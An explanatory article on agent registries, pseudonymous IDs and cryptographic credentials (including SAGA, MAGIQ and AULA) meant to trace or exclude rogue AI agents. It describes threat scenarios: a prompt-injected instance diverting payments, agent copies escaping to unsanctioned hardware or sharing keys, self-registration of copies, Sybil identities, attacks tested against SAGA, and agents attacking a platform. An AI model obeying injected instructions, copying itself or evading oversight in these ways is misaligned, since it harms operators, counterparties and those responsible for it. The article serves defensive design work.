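# Agent identity registries and instance credentials: can they isolate rogue AI agents?

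## What are agent registries and instance credentials, and what problem are they meant to solve?

An agent registry is a record, kept by a trusted body, of which AI agents exist, who is responsible for each one, and whether its identifier is still valid. An instance credential is data that one running copy of an AI system can use to prove that it appears in such a record. Agents here are AI systems that plan and carry out actions in open-ended settings, such as buying goods online or making phone calls. Since about 2024, researchers, standards bodies and companies have proposed registries and credentials for agents. They hope these will let banks, cloud providers, websites and other agents find out who is responsible for an agent, and turn away any agent for which nobody is responsible.

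The proposals respond to a rapid rise in agent activity. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite a July 2026 report from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, which found that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human and that requests from AI agents have grown by over 1,700%. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that same month, the link to OpenAI became known only afterwards. Hadfield and her co-authors expect harder cases, such as a malicious user who hides their involvement, or an AI with no human behind it that runs on poorly monitored machines. Anyone harmed by such an agent would have nobody to hold responsible.

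### One model, many instances

A language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Agents are hard to tell apart because a company can load one file and serve thousands of conversations from it at once, and anyone who obtains the file can start more.

Knowing which model an agent runs doesn't distinguish it from other agents running the same model. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) discusses identifying an agent by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's weights. Two agents from the same release have the same hash, so it identifies only their release. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) similarly treats two deployments of the same weights as one identity at the level of the model, even if they behave differently.

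Behaviour is not a much better identifier. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same weights can produce different outputs from the same input, so there is no stable pattern to match against. Ramil and colleagues propose a behavioural profile, built from measures such as response time and refusal rate, to expose operators who secretly swap one model for another. But two copies of the same model would probably have much the same profile.

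A bank dealing with an agent over a network cannot tell a legitimate agent from a rogue one by the agent's own characteristics. The legitimate agent needs to hold something that the rogue one lacks.

An instance would hold the credential. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an instance as a context window together with an initial user. The context window is the text the model is working from, which includes its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its actions. For most purposes, an instance is one chat session. If the user regenerates a reply, that creates a second instance, because the two branches can then develop separately.

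The definition separates instances by cause and effect. One instance influences another only if they interact or act on something they share, such as a bank account. A past malfunction is therefore much stronger evidence about the instance that malfunctioned than about the others. For example, one instance may read a web page with hidden instructions that take it over (an attack known as prompt injection) while the others are unaffected. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, add tools and memory to the definition and compare an instance to a process in an operating system, where each running program has its own number and an administrator can stop one without affecting the others. The boundary between instances is an abstraction, though, since a single chip may well process requests from several of them in one batch.

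### IDs, credentials and registries

The operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent and is legally answerable for it. Many authors write "principal" or "deployer" instead, but these terms do not always mean the same thing. Chan, Kolt and their co-authors use "deployer" for a company such as OpenAI that runs systems on behalf of users, which leaves open whether the company or the user should answer for a given act.

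In the same paper, an agent ID has two parts. The identifier is a unique string that refers to one instance. The attributes are information attached to it, such as the deployer's name, test results, certifications or a link to past incidents. The paper models the ID on an aircraft's tail number, which an inspector can use to look up that plane's maintenance history and facts about every plane of its type.

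An ID is only a label that anyone can copy. A credential is data that lets its holder prove a claim, for example that this instance is registered to operator X. An agent gets its credential at enrolment, when an issuer checks the applicant. The registry then records which IDs exist, who answers for them and which remain valid. A counterparty is any person, service or other agent that must decide whether to deal with the agent. If something goes wrong, the issuer can revoke the credential, which means declaring it invalid before its expiry date.

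Hadfield and colleagues compare the arrangement to a licence plate. A passer-by learns little from the plate, but someone with good reason can use it to trace the car to a person.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), left basic questions open: whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last for a single task, whether to tie it to particular hardware or to an organisation, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys.

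### Proof by signature

Most of the proposals rely on public-key cryptography, the technique behind the padlock in a web browser. Software generates a pair of large numbers, a private key and a public key. The holder keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. The holder can use the private key to compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits both the key and that exact message, but nobody can feasibly compute the private key from the public key.

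Ramil and colleagues set out how an agent uses this to prove its identity:

1. The agent presents its ID.
2. The counterparty picks a message *c*, the challenge, and sends it.
3. The agent computes the signature σ = Sign(private key, *c*) and returns it.
4. The counterparty looks up the public key on record for that ID and accepts if σ checks out.

If *c* is new each time, an impostor cannot reuse a recording of an earlier exchange. Knowing somebody else's ID doesn't help either, because the impostor cannot produce σ.

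The counterparty still needs a reason to believe that the public key belongs to the intended agent. A certificate provides one. It is a statement signed by an issuer that ties a public key to a name and usually to an expiry date. For example, it might tie a key to instance 17, operated by company X, until Friday. A counterparty that trusts the issuer can check the certificate using only the issuer's public key. Websites have worked this way for decades, with certificate authorities as the issuers. The signature remains mathematically valid even after the issuer stops vouching for the key, so revocation requires either a separate channel, such as a published list, or certificates that expire quickly.

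Chan, Kolt and their co-authors list four conditions for trusting an ID: nobody has altered it in transit, its claimed author created it, it belongs to the instance presenting it, and the counterparty trusts the author. Signatures deal well with the first two. The third is the difficult one for rogue agents, because an attacker may attach a genuine ID to their own instance, which the paper calls instance spoofing. The fourth is a social matter, and the paper does not address it or whether the ID's attributes are accurate.

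A signature shows only that whoever answered can use the private key. Ramil and colleagues note that copying a model does not automatically copy its key, which is true as long as the copier cannot reach the key. Otsuka and colleagues, however, argue that because anyone with the weights can run many copies, nobody can enforce the uniqueness of an instance without binding it to hardware. One tool for that is attestation, a signed statement by hardware about which machine or software is running. They add that even then, a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee how it will behave.

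### Why existing labels fall short

Agents already carry several kinds of labels, most commonly an API token or API key, a string of characters that a program sends with each request to an online service. Chan and colleagues object that a token usually identifies a user or a device, and only at the service that issued it. A service that notices a malfunctioning agent can cancel its token, but the agent can move to another service, which has no way to link it to the earlier malfunction. In their 2025 paper, they add that tokens cannot link a sub-agent to the agent that created it and don't help when two agents interact directly.

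Many tokens also provide very little evidence of who is using them. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* explains that static API keys and bearer tokens work for any person or program that gets hold of them.

A user account distinguishes one user from another, but not the agent instances that a single user runs. When people lend an agent their own login, which NIST describes as a common pattern, the service may be unable to tell the agent from the person, and its logs will attribute actions to an employee who never took or approved them. A model's name is even less reliable as identification, since any program can send the words "I am Claude". Network addresses are also unreliable because they change and several users may share one.

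These weak labels are still the norm. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right. A registry that issues one credential per instance would be a large change for most organisations.

### A company with 100 instances

Suppose a freight company runs 100 instances of an open model (one whose weights anyone can download) to book lorries and pay suppliers through a bank. The company has enrolled every instance in a registry, and each has its own ID, private key and certificate. Together they form a sanctioned deployment, a set of instances that a registered operator runs under the registry's rules. Things can go wrong in three ways.

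Instance 17 reads a web page with hidden instructions and begins to divert payments. It still runs on the company's machines and still has its key, which makes it a credentialed rogue. The bank sends its challenge, receives a correct signature and lets the payment through. The ID system has worked correctly, since the agent really is instance 17.

An escaped copy is a rogue instance that runs outside any sanctioned deployment. For example, someone might copy instance 42 to rented machines that the company does not control, or the instance might copy itself there. The original may keep booking lorries. The copy can pass for instance 42 only if it also has that instance's private key.

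In the third case, the company is not at fault. A stranger downloads the same open model and uses it to make scam calls, without ever applying to the registry. This is an unregistered deployment, meaning that a person deliberately runs agents outside the system. Such an agent may do exactly what its owner wants, but it counts as a rogue instance because no accountable operator controls it. In that sense, a hobbyist's unregistered agent that only compares flight prices is also a rogue instance.

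A fourth possibility is that the stranger does enrol, but many times under different names. This is a Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many by holding many identities. Every credential is valid, but there are fewer people behind them than there appear to be.

### Tracing, informing and excluding

An ID can do three jobs, and they make very different demands.

Tracing happens after the harm. Chan and colleagues imagine a scammer whose agent uses several AI companies to create sub-agents that make phone calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID in its call records. When victims complain, investigators follow the links from the sub-agents to the parent agent and then to the user. This requires somebody to have kept the ID and a registry or deployer to answer the investigators' request, but it doesn't require anyone to refuse service. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that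 police could often identify the user through network addresses instead, so the ID might only save them time.

An ID can also help a counterparty decide whether to deal with an agent. For instance, before handing over sensitive data, a user might want an auditor's certificate that nobody has hijacked the agent receiving it. Here the agent's attributes matter more than its identifier, and a signature cannot ensure that they are true. Hadfield and her co-authors would let the counterparty choose whether to ask for nothing, only proof that an ID exists, or details such as the agent's authorisation.

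Exclusion means refusing agents that have no ID, and it is the hardest of the three jobs. It is easy to confuse with intervention, which is milder. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors, also gives agent identifiers three functions: letting counterparties verify whom they are dealing with, attributing actions afterwards, and supporting intervention when a system malfunctions or causes harm. That kind of intervention starts from an agent with an ID, whose operator someone can contact. It can't be used against the agent the scammer runs at home, which has no ID.

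Part of the difficulty is getting enough parties to adopt agent IDs. Chan and colleagues observed in 2025 that the IDs are useful only if other parties can recognise them, whereas a tool for undoing an agent's mistakes helps even its first adopter. Excluding agents requires wider adoption than recognising their IDs does. Similarly, a telephone company with good records can trace a scam that passed through its network, but an unregistered scammer can keep operating as long as one other company doesn't check its customers.

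A second problem in the same paper is that an agent without an ID can pose as a person or a script. A service that expects only agents can demand an ID from every caller, but most services also deal with people and ordinary software, which don't have agent IDs. Tests that try to tell humans from machines might catch these agents for a while, if agents keep behaving differently enough from people and other software.

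Excluding agents without IDs could also harm innocent people who run their own agents, by locking them out of services or forcing them to rent from a large deployer. For this reason, Chan, Kolt and their co-authors suggested in 2024 that a service might slow down instances without IDs but should still let them in. They were more open to a strict requirement where the stakes are high, as with large financial transfers.

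## Which registries have been proposed, and whom would they hold accountable?

Proposals for agent registries have grown stricter since 2024, when Chan and colleagues suggested that AI companies attach IDs to the instances they run and that services stay open to instances without one. The most recent design, in *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), is a registry whose participants would turn away every unregistered agent.

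In 2025, Chan and colleagues described how to tie an agent to a legal person. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) draws on corporate law to propose a voluntary register. In August 2026, Hadfield and colleagues published a design that hides the operator's name from most counterparties.

| Proposal | What gets an ID | Who issues it | Who answers for the agent | Who may look it up | What happens to an agent without one |
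|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, 2024 | Each instance | The company that runs the system for users | Left open between that company and the user | Whoever deals with the instance; auditors and regulators through records | It keeps access, perhaps at a slower rate |
| Chan and colleagues, 2025 | Each instance | Left open, including whether a registry is needed | A person or company bound to the agent | Authorised parties, possibly through a trusted intermediary | Services that expect only agents could refuse it |
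| Werbach, March 2026 | Each agent | A decentralised register on a blockchain | The deployer named in the entry | Insurers, courts and counterparties | Its deployer forgoes legal protections |
| Hadfield and colleagues, August 2026 | Each agent | Third-party registries | The person or company it acts for | Counterparties, if the agent permits; escrowed data only through due process | It depends on the activity, since checks are optional |
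| Blycha and colleagues, November 2026 | Each AI system, including copies | An independent registry that a state runs or accredits | An identified legal person | Anyone, but without the owner's name | Every participant refuses it |

### IDs from the company that runs the agent

In the 2024 proposal, the company that serves the model issues the IDs, because it can see when a user opens a new session. Chan and colleagues suggest a two-part identifier, with one part shared by every instance of a system and the other unique to the instance. They recommend starting by attaching a system card (the developer's description of a system and its test results), a database of the system's incidents, and links to any instance that created this one or was created by it. The attached information could also cover the instructions the instance is working from and its relationship to other instances.

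Services, users and other agents would receive the ID while dealing with the instance. Auditors and regulators could obtain it later from sources such as a service's records. Some attributes would go to fewer recipients. For example, if an ID included the user's identity, perhaps only public authorities should see it.

In one of their scenarios, a user's agent visits many websites to recommend products and media, then begins to spam discussion forums and overload other services. Each service blocks the agent and reports its ID to the company that runs it. Because the reports all carry the same ID, the company can see that one agent is causing trouble in several places and shut it down, which no single service could do. The scheme fails if the company ignores the reports.

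It also fails if there is no such company. The freight company in the earlier example runs an open model on its own machines, and so does the scammer. For people who run their own agents, Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues certificates to websites automatically, and leave the details to future work. An automatic issuer would keep hobbyists from being locked out. But Let's Encrypt only checks that an applicant controls a website, and a similar service for agents could give scammers IDs without identifying them.

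Even a reputable issuer can attach outdated information. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card it published with the first one. The paper suggests regular audits to catch such errors.

### Tying an agent to a person

An ID that names an instance and the company running it may still leave unclear whose agent it is. In their 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues call the missing step identity binding, which means verifying the identity of a person or company and then linking it to the agent or its actions. That person or company might be the user, a manager who reviews the agent's work, or an insurer that has taken on some of the responsibility.

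Binding can work without publishing anyone's name. The agent might reveal only that a real person is responsible for it, while a trusted intermediary keeps the name. Internet providers already play a similar role when they identify a customer for a criminal investigation. The paper leaves open who could ask the intermediary for a name and on what grounds. It also leaves open which actions to link to a person, since linking every mouse click is probably infeasible.

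Banks already verify their customers, so an agent that uses a bank account can be traced to somebody. But many other services know their users only by a pseudonym. The 2025 paper cites the case of a person who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from many fake accounts. A platform that required a verified person behind each account or agent would make that kind of fraud harder.

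The same paper proposes certification, in which a user, deployer or auditor makes a checkable claim about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much autonomy it has. Certification is only as useful as the certifier. TrustArc, formerly TRUSTe, certified websites' privacy policies but often carried out no checks. One study that Chan and colleagues cite found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. The same could happen with an agent registry if the operators with the most to hide are the most eager to be certified.

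To give operators a reason to register, Werbach proposes three tiers of registration with legal protection as the incentive. Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier. Standard registration records defined facts about the agent and confers legal protections, including limited liability, though courts could set the limit aside. Full registration also requires the operator to post a surety bond, which provides money if something goes wrong, and to adopt a dispute-resolution contract that both people and software can read. Werbach expects this information to make insurance for agents workable, so that the system can sustain itself without a government mandate.

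This would suit a freight company that worries about being sued. It offers little to a scammer, who doesn't plan to be found and has no use for limited liability. The bond could help victims of a registered agent that malfunctions, but victims of an unregistered agent would have no bond to claim against.

The European Union's AI Act makes registration compulsory, but only for listed high-risk systems. Providers must enter themselves and their systems in an EU database before putting the systems on the market. Blycha and colleagues object that registration does not constrain what a system does once it is running, and that the requirement probably misses most agents.

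### Pseudonyms, profiles and escrow

The August 2026 design came out of a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry, and standards and regulatory bodies. It aims to make every registered agent traceable while revealing very little to most counterparties. Hadfield and colleagues would have each agent register with a third-party registry, which would link it to the person or company it acts for and give it a pairwise pseudonymous identifier. In identity systems, "pairwise" usually means that each counterparty sees a different identifier for the same party. A bookshop and a hotel would each recognise a returning agent, but they could not tell from its identifiers that they were dealing with the same one.

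The identifier shows that someone is responsible for the agent without showing who. A counterparty that needs to know more can consult the agent's profile, which the agent registers in advance and may allow others to query. The standard contents would include:

- a "bill of materials" listing the underlying models, the tests they have been through and the company that provides the agent;
- the person or company on whose behalf the agent ultimately acts;
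- what the agent may do and who authorised it.

Other fields would depend on the industry, and might describe what the agent is trying to achieve.

Checks are optional, so a shop selling a paperback might skip them, while a bank could ask for proof that the agent is authorized to move a large sum. A neutral third party would hold the most sensitive information in escrow. This could include the operator's identity, parts of the profile and the links between a pseudonym and the agent behind it. If the agent caused harm, the third party would release some or all of this information in response to due process of law.

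The design therefore holds operators accountable mainly after something has gone wrong. Each industry's requirements determine whether it also excludes rogue agents. Hadfield and colleagues want stricter requirements for opening bank accounts, renting AI chips and synthesising biological materials, just as people need identification to open an account but not to pay in cash. They say the system needs no new law or government body and could begin with companies adopting existing and proposed standards. That makes it easier to start but leaves each company free to skip the checks.

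The article does not explain how a registry would verify that an applicant has the operator it claims. If a scammer can register under a stolen or invented name, investigators who open the escrow will find the wrong person or nobody.

### Refusing unregistered agents

Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would give each AI system a registry entry tied to an identified legal person. The registry would reject agents whose ownership is unclear. It would be independent of the companies that build and run agents, so governments would not have to rely on vendors' claims about their own products. Each country would eventually run the registry for people and companies based there, or accredit someone else to run it.

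Registration also ties the entry to a specific system through a cryptographic commitment to the system's identity and state, a kind of fingerprint that software can check later. If an operator replaces the system with a different one, the check should fail. Each copy needs its own entry, linked to the agent that made the copy.

AULA attaches machine-readable contracts and policies to each entry. Before the agent acts, a component called the legal interlock checks the proposed action against these documents and can allow it, block it or refer it to a named person. When the agent deals with another organisation, it presents its authority, which that organisation checks against the registry. Blycha and colleagues describe another design, from September 2026 by Avishka Wickramaratna, in which each registered agent would have a spending limit, borrowing restrictions and an expiry date.

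The strictest part of AULA is its admission rule, under which a participating organisation refuses to deal with unregistered agents. An organisation can adopt the rule without waiting for others to join, just as a bank can refuse a customer who won't identify themselves. Software that controls the connections of the organisation's own agents could apply the rule automatically. The rule also covers agents that employees install without permission. These agents have no credential that the organisation's systems accept, so they cannot complete any action that those systems check.

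An AI with no human behind it could not register. If a registered agent later lost its operator, its authority would lapse when its credential expired or it missed a required check-in, and participants would then refuse it. In principle, this would handle some of the hardest cases for accountability, because participants can refuse an agent without first finding out who made it.

Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that someone "with means and motive can still operate outside the framework". If someone runs a copy of an open model on hardware that no participant controls, AULA affects that copy only when it tries to deal with a participant. They expect the reduction in harm to rise with the proportion of agents registered. They therefore want registration to become a condition of deployment early, before large numbers of agents are running outside the system.

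No results yet show how large that reduction would be. A supercomputing facility is running simulations that compare agents under AULA with agents under existing controls, but the findings will appear in a later paper. Blycha and colleagues also say that their statements about what the architecture prevents are design claims that still need a formal specification and an explicit model of possible attacks.

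A government that adopts AULA would also depend on Nooriam, the company that developed and currently maintains the system's two open protocols. The government could replace its registry software, but it would still rely on the maintainer for the specification, testing and certification. The paper suggests that an independent standards body could eventually take over from Nooriam.

### Tracking, profiling and state control

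The information that lets investigators trace a harmful agent also lets other people track a harmless one. Chan and colleagues set out much of this objection themselves in 2024. Services could record and compare the IDs they encounter, much as advertisers use cookies to follow people between websites. A personal assistant that runs for months would leave a detailed account of its user's tastes. Companies might also rank people by their agents' records and unfairly turn some people away.

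IDs could make individual agents easier to manipulate. Advertisers could feed an agent prompts that steer its purchases, political groups could use the agent to influence its user's vote, and governments could try to impose rules on particular agents. In 2025, Chan and colleagues added that attackers could use leaked logs to find valuable targets and learn which websites to infect. They also worried that less anonymity would deter whistleblowers and put some people in physical danger.

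Checking whether agents are safe increases the risk to privacy. An issuer that vouched for an agent's safety might need to see its model, its instructions and the information it holds, because its behaviour depends on all three. For a personal assistant, that information could include its user's illnesses, travel plans and relationships. In a country without independent courts, such an issuer would give the state access to these details of people's private lives.

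Requiring IDs only for agents that businesses and governments run could limit the danger. Personal agents would need only an ordinary account, and investigators would need a court order to learn more. But services would then have to deal with agents that claim to be personal, and a rogue agent could claim this too.

People might have little choice about joining. Chan and colleagues point out that if agents with IDs come to prefer dealing with one another, those without may be at a severe disadvantage. Users would then have to accept the tracking to get ordinary things done. Hadfield and colleagues note that people who don't use agents at all may have to keep proving that they are human.

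Pseudonyms and escrow address some of these objections. Pairwise identifiers work best against tracking by shops and advertisers, because two companies cannot match their records using the identifier alone. The companies can still match other details, such as a delivery address that an agent gives to both. According to the 2024 paper, even timestamps and descriptions of an agent's activities could identify its user.

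Escrow offers weaker protection against the state, because it depends on the legal process for opening it. A government may be able to compel even a third-party registry it doesn't run to hand over names. AULA has the same weakness more directly. Its public record omits the owner's name, but the registrar holds the name and discloses it as local law provides. Each country would keep the registry for its own residents, so a dissident's agent would be on record with the government the dissident fears.

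Neither measure limits the power to exclude. A government that can order a registry to cancel an entry can shut an agent out of every service that checks the registry, without learning anything private about the agent's user. The agent might only run more slowly under the 2024 proposal, but every participant would refuse it under AULA. A registry strict enough to be useful against rogue agents would also do more damage if abused.

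### Connecting reports about the same agent

Pairwise pseudonyms also make it harder for services to compare records when they have good reason to. Suppose the freight company's hijacked instance 17 diverts one payment at a bank, makes a few false bookings on a lorry marketplace and orders fuel from a supplier to the wrong address. Each business sees something odd, but none sees enough to conclude that the agent has gone rogue.

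If instance 17 shows the same ID to the bank, the marketplace and the fuel supplier, they can warn each other about it or report it to the issuer. Chan and colleagues list detecting harm across several platforms as one use of agent IDs. With pairwise identifiers, the bank knows the instance as A, the marketplace as B and the fuel supplier as C. If the bank warns the others about A, they cannot tell that the warning concerns an agent they deal with.

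Hadfield and colleagues do not discuss this problem, but their design contains the information needed to solve it. The registry, or the escrow holder if the links are in escrow, can work out that A, B and C are the same agent. It could match complaints from all three businesses without revealing who operates the agent. It might then ask the freight company to investigate, or tell each business that the identifier it knows is no longer valid.

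This would give the registry a much larger job than issuing identifiers and answering queries. It would need authority to match complaints without waiting for a court, because an agent that moves money in seconds could do a lot of damage during the wait. It would also need rules about how much evidence justifies action, and a way to deal with competitors who file false complaints. The 2024 paper warned that overreliance on IDs could lead to false accusations against people who lack the resources to defend themselves.

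The registry would also learn more about everyone, because each query or complaint could reveal which services an agent uses and when. The record of activity that pseudonyms hide from individual businesses could build up at the registry, where a data breach or an overreaching government could expose it all at once. Several registries would reduce that risk but make harm harder to spot. A company could split its agents between two registries, and neither would see the full pattern unless they shared complaints.

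Banning one pseudonym may not achieve much. If the bank refuses instance 17, instance 18 arrives under a different pseudonym, and the bank can't tell that the two are connected. The registry records that both belong to the freight company, but the bank would learn this only if it asked for the operator's identity and the agent disclosed it.

AULA instead gives each agent a single entry that anyone can look up, and the agent tells its counterparties who is responsible for it, so businesses could compare records directly. The design also compares signed records from both sides of a transaction. Blycha and colleagues say that combining these records could reveal patterns across many agents that no single agent shows. But operators lose much of the anonymity that pairwise identifiers would give them.

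A registry could combine the two approaches according to the stakes. Agents could use pairwise identifiers for everyday purchases and a single shared identifier for large payments or for renting AI chips, where Hadfield and colleagues already want stricter checks. Banks and cloud providers could then directly warn one another about a rogue agent, while shops would still have to rely on the registry.

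## How does an agent prove that it is registered?

A bank can refuse unregistered agents only if it can recognise a registered one quickly and over a network. In most designs, the bank sends the agent a random message and the agent signs it. This exchange is one step in a procedure that starts when the agent enrols, and each step rules out a different kind of impostor.

### One payment from start to finish

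Suppose instance 37 of the freight company's 100 instances wants to pay a supplier £4,000.

1. Before instance 37 starts work, the company applies to an issuer. The issuer checks that the company exists and that the applicant may act for it. This keeps out people who won't identify themselves. The later steps can't make up for a careless issuer, who might give a valid credential to an invented company.
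2. Software on the company's machine generates a private key and a public key for instance 37. Only the public key goes to the issuer, so a thief who copies the issuer's files won't find the instance's private key there. The software also signs a message from the issuer, to show that the company holds the matching private key and hasn't submitted somebody else's public key.
3. The issuer signs a certificate that ties the public key to instance 37, the company and an expiry date. The company can't later extend the date or change the name, because any change would invalidate the signature.
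4. Some weeks later, instance 37 contacts the bank and presents its certificate. The bank replies with a new random number, so an impostor can't reuse a recorded reply.
5. The instance's software signs the random number, the bank's name and the payment order together. Someone who has copied the certificate but lacks the private key can't do this. Signing the bank's name stops a dishonest shop from forwarding the bank's challenge to instance 37 and using the reply as its own. Signing the order stops anyone from attaching the reply to a different payment.
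6. The bank checks the reply against the public key in the certificate, and the certificate against the issuer's public key. If the bank doesn't know the issuer, it looks for a second certificate in which a body it does trust vouches for that issuer. A scammer can set up a fake issuer and sign any number of certificates, but this chain won't lead to anyone the bank trusts. The bank also checks the expiry date.
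7. The bank asks the registry whether the certificate is still valid. Without this lookup, it would accept a credential that the issuer withdrew yesterday. The lookup helps only if somebody has noticed a problem and the registry has recorded it.
8. The bank decides whether to make the payment. It now knows which instance's key signed the order and who answers for that instance, but it may not know whether instance 37 is allowed to spend £4,000.

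One way to answer that last question is with a delegation token, a signed statement of what an agent may do on someone's behalf. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes a design by South and colleagues that builds these tokens on OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets an app use part of someone's account without knowing their password. Users can describe an agent's permissions in ordinary language, and software turns the description into a structured form for them to review. The freight company's token might let instance 37 pay approved suppliers up to £5,000 at a time. The bank would check each order against those limits.

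### Forged IDs and borrowed IDs

Three of the conditions that Chan and colleagues set for trusting an ID each guard against a different attack. Signatures deal with tampering, in which somebody alters the ID on its way to the bank, and with ID spoofing, in which somebody creates a false ID in a reputable issuer's name. The paper also suggests TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic, against tampering. The remaining attack is instance spoofing, in which somebody presents instance 37's genuine ID on behalf of a different instance.

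Chan and colleagues point to C2PA, a standard for attaching verifiable statements about origin to content such as photos, as a model for preventing instance spoofing. A similar statement could tie each of an agent's outputs to the instance that produced it. In a long exchange, each statement could include a cryptographic link to the previous one. But the bank can only check that the right key signed each statement, so the signatures prevent spoofing only if no other instance can use instance 37's private key.

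That depends partly on how the company builds its agents. An ordinary program running alongside the language model normally computes signatures for it. If the key is in a file that the agent can read, a copy of the agent that takes the file can pass as instance 37, and so can other instances with access to the file. It is safer to keep the key in a separate program that signs certain kinds of request and never reveals the key. A hijacked instance 37 could still ask that program to sign a bad payment, but it couldn't take the key elsewhere.

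### How SAGA controls contact between agents

SAGA, a working system from Northeastern University, adds a requirement to the bank's check. An agent must prove its identity and also have permission from the owner of the agent it wants to contact. A central service, the Provider, keeps the registry and enforces the owners' rules about who may contact their agents.

Before registering an agent, a user registers with the Provider by submitting an email address, a password and a certificate for their own public key. The Provider uses an outside identity service to confirm that the user is a real person. The user then names the agent, generates its keys, and signs a record that includes the agent's device and network address. An agent's ID combines the user's ID with the agent's name, as in "alice@company.com:calendar_agent". The Provider checks that the ID and address are unique, verifies the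 signatures, and adds its own signature to the record.

Each user also writes a contact policy, which lists the agents that may contact the user's own agent and gives each a budget. In one example, Syros and colleagues allow 25 units for any agent at a company, 10 for the company's calendar agents and 15 for Alice's calendar agent. The most specific rule applies, so Alice's calendar agent gets 15. An agent that matches no rule can't make contact.

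The units are one-time keys, which the user creates in advance. The user gives the public halves to the Provider, and the agent keeps the private halves. If instance 37 wants to arrange a delivery with a supplier's booking agent, the process works as follows:

1. Instance 37 asks the Provider for access. If the supplier's contact policy allows it, the Provider sends the booking agent's details and one of its public one-time keys, and reduces the remaining budget by one.
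2. The two agents connect directly and check each other's certificates. Instance 37 presents the one-time key and the Provider's signature on its own record.
3. Both agents compute the same secret using a method called Diffie–Hellman key exchange. If instance 37 has a private key *a* and the one-time key has a private half *b*, their public keys are g^a and g^b, where g is a number that everyone knows and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. Instance 37 computes (g^b)^a and the booking agent computes (g^a)^b, which are equal. An eavesdropper who sees only the public keys can't feasibly compute this number.
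4. The booking agent creates an access token and encrypts it with a key derived from the shared secret. The token contains an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and instance 37's public key.
5. Instance 37 attaches the token to each request. When the token expires or reaches its limit, the instance has to go back to the Provider for another one-time key.

The Provider takes no part in the conversation after the first step, so it doesn't have to handle every message. But if instance 37 goes rogue, it can keep using a valid token until the token runs out or the supplier blocks it. Owners can shorten this period by issuing tokens that allow fewer requests, at the cost of more trips to the Provider. Syros and colleagues model the cost of *m* requests as:

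(round-trip time to the Provider + computing time) × *m*/*Q*, rounding *m*/*Q* up to a whole number

*Q* is the number of requests each token allows. An agent that makes 100 requests needs 10 tokens if *Q* is 10 and 100 tokens if *Q* is 1.

### What SAGA withstands, and what it costs

SAGA's threat model includes malicious agents that their owners have registered and legitimate agents that an attacker has taken over. It also includes agents that copy themselves, agents that share their keys with others, and people who create many identities.

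Syros and colleagues tested eight attacks on SAGA, which blocked seven. It rejected agents that had no valid certificate, lacked a token or one-time key, or used an expired token. It also stopped an agent from using a token issued to another agent, passing off another agent's registration as its own, contacting an agent whose policy excluded it, or registering copies of itself. In the eighth, a malicious agent had a valid token, and SAGA let the agent in until the token reached its limit.

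In the test with somebody else's token, SAGA rejects the token because the public key inside it doesn't match the agent presenting it. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because if an agent gives a copy of itself both its tokens and its private keys, the copy can act as the original. Syros and colleagues argue that the copy is still limited to the original's contacts and budget, but those limits only contain the copy and don't detect it.

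SAGA's protection against registering copies also relies on the outside identity service to distinguish people from agents, and assumes that attackers cannot impersonate other users. An agent that got past that service could register other agents, and SAGA has no second check for this.

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2026) also analysed *SAGA* with ProVerif and Verifpal, two programs that look for flaws in cryptographic protocols. They report proofs that registration and communication are authenticated and that communication stays secret, even if an attacker can intercept messages and make up new ones, provided the attacker can't break the underlying cryptography. They state that SAGA isn't meant to prevent prompt injection.

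The checks add very little time. Registration takes the Provider about 0.2 seconds per user or agent, and the cryptography for each token takes about 7 milliseconds. Syros and colleagues had agents schedule meetings, file expense reports and write blog posts, and modelled the delay with two agents in Asia and Europe and a Provider on the US west coast. SAGA added 0.165 seconds to each task. Even the quickest task, the expense report, took about 28 seconds without SAGA, so SAGA added less than 0.6% to the time. The language models were by far the slowest part. By the NDSS presentation, measured capacity had reached about 270 million agents, with the registry split into seven parts.

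However, everyone has to trust the Provider. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) shows that a compromised Provider could admit users without checking who they are, which would leave their agents untraceable. The strongest remedy has several copies of the Provider agree on each operation, but the system could then handle only about 1% as many common requests as SAGA. Monitoring the Provider for misconduct kept about 95% of SAGA's capacity for these requests, and having users' own agents audit it kept about 85%. The last two methods protect against most of the attacks, but they detect misconduct rather than prevent it.

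### MAGIQ: budgets for each message

A large quantum computer could work out private keys from public ones, which could break SAGA's cryptography and most of what protects the web today. Under a draft timetable, NIST would discourage the vulnerable methods from 2030 and disallow them after 2035. *MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) presents a system similar to SAGA, with signatures and encrypted connections meant to resist quantum attacks.

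MAGIQ also gives owners more control over their own agents. SAGA's policies limit incoming requests, so the supplier can limit instance 37 but the freight company can't. In MAGIQ, the freight company could also limit which agents instance 37 contacts, how many sessions it has with them, how many messages it sends and how long it stays active. It could set one overall limit for a task that involves several other agents.

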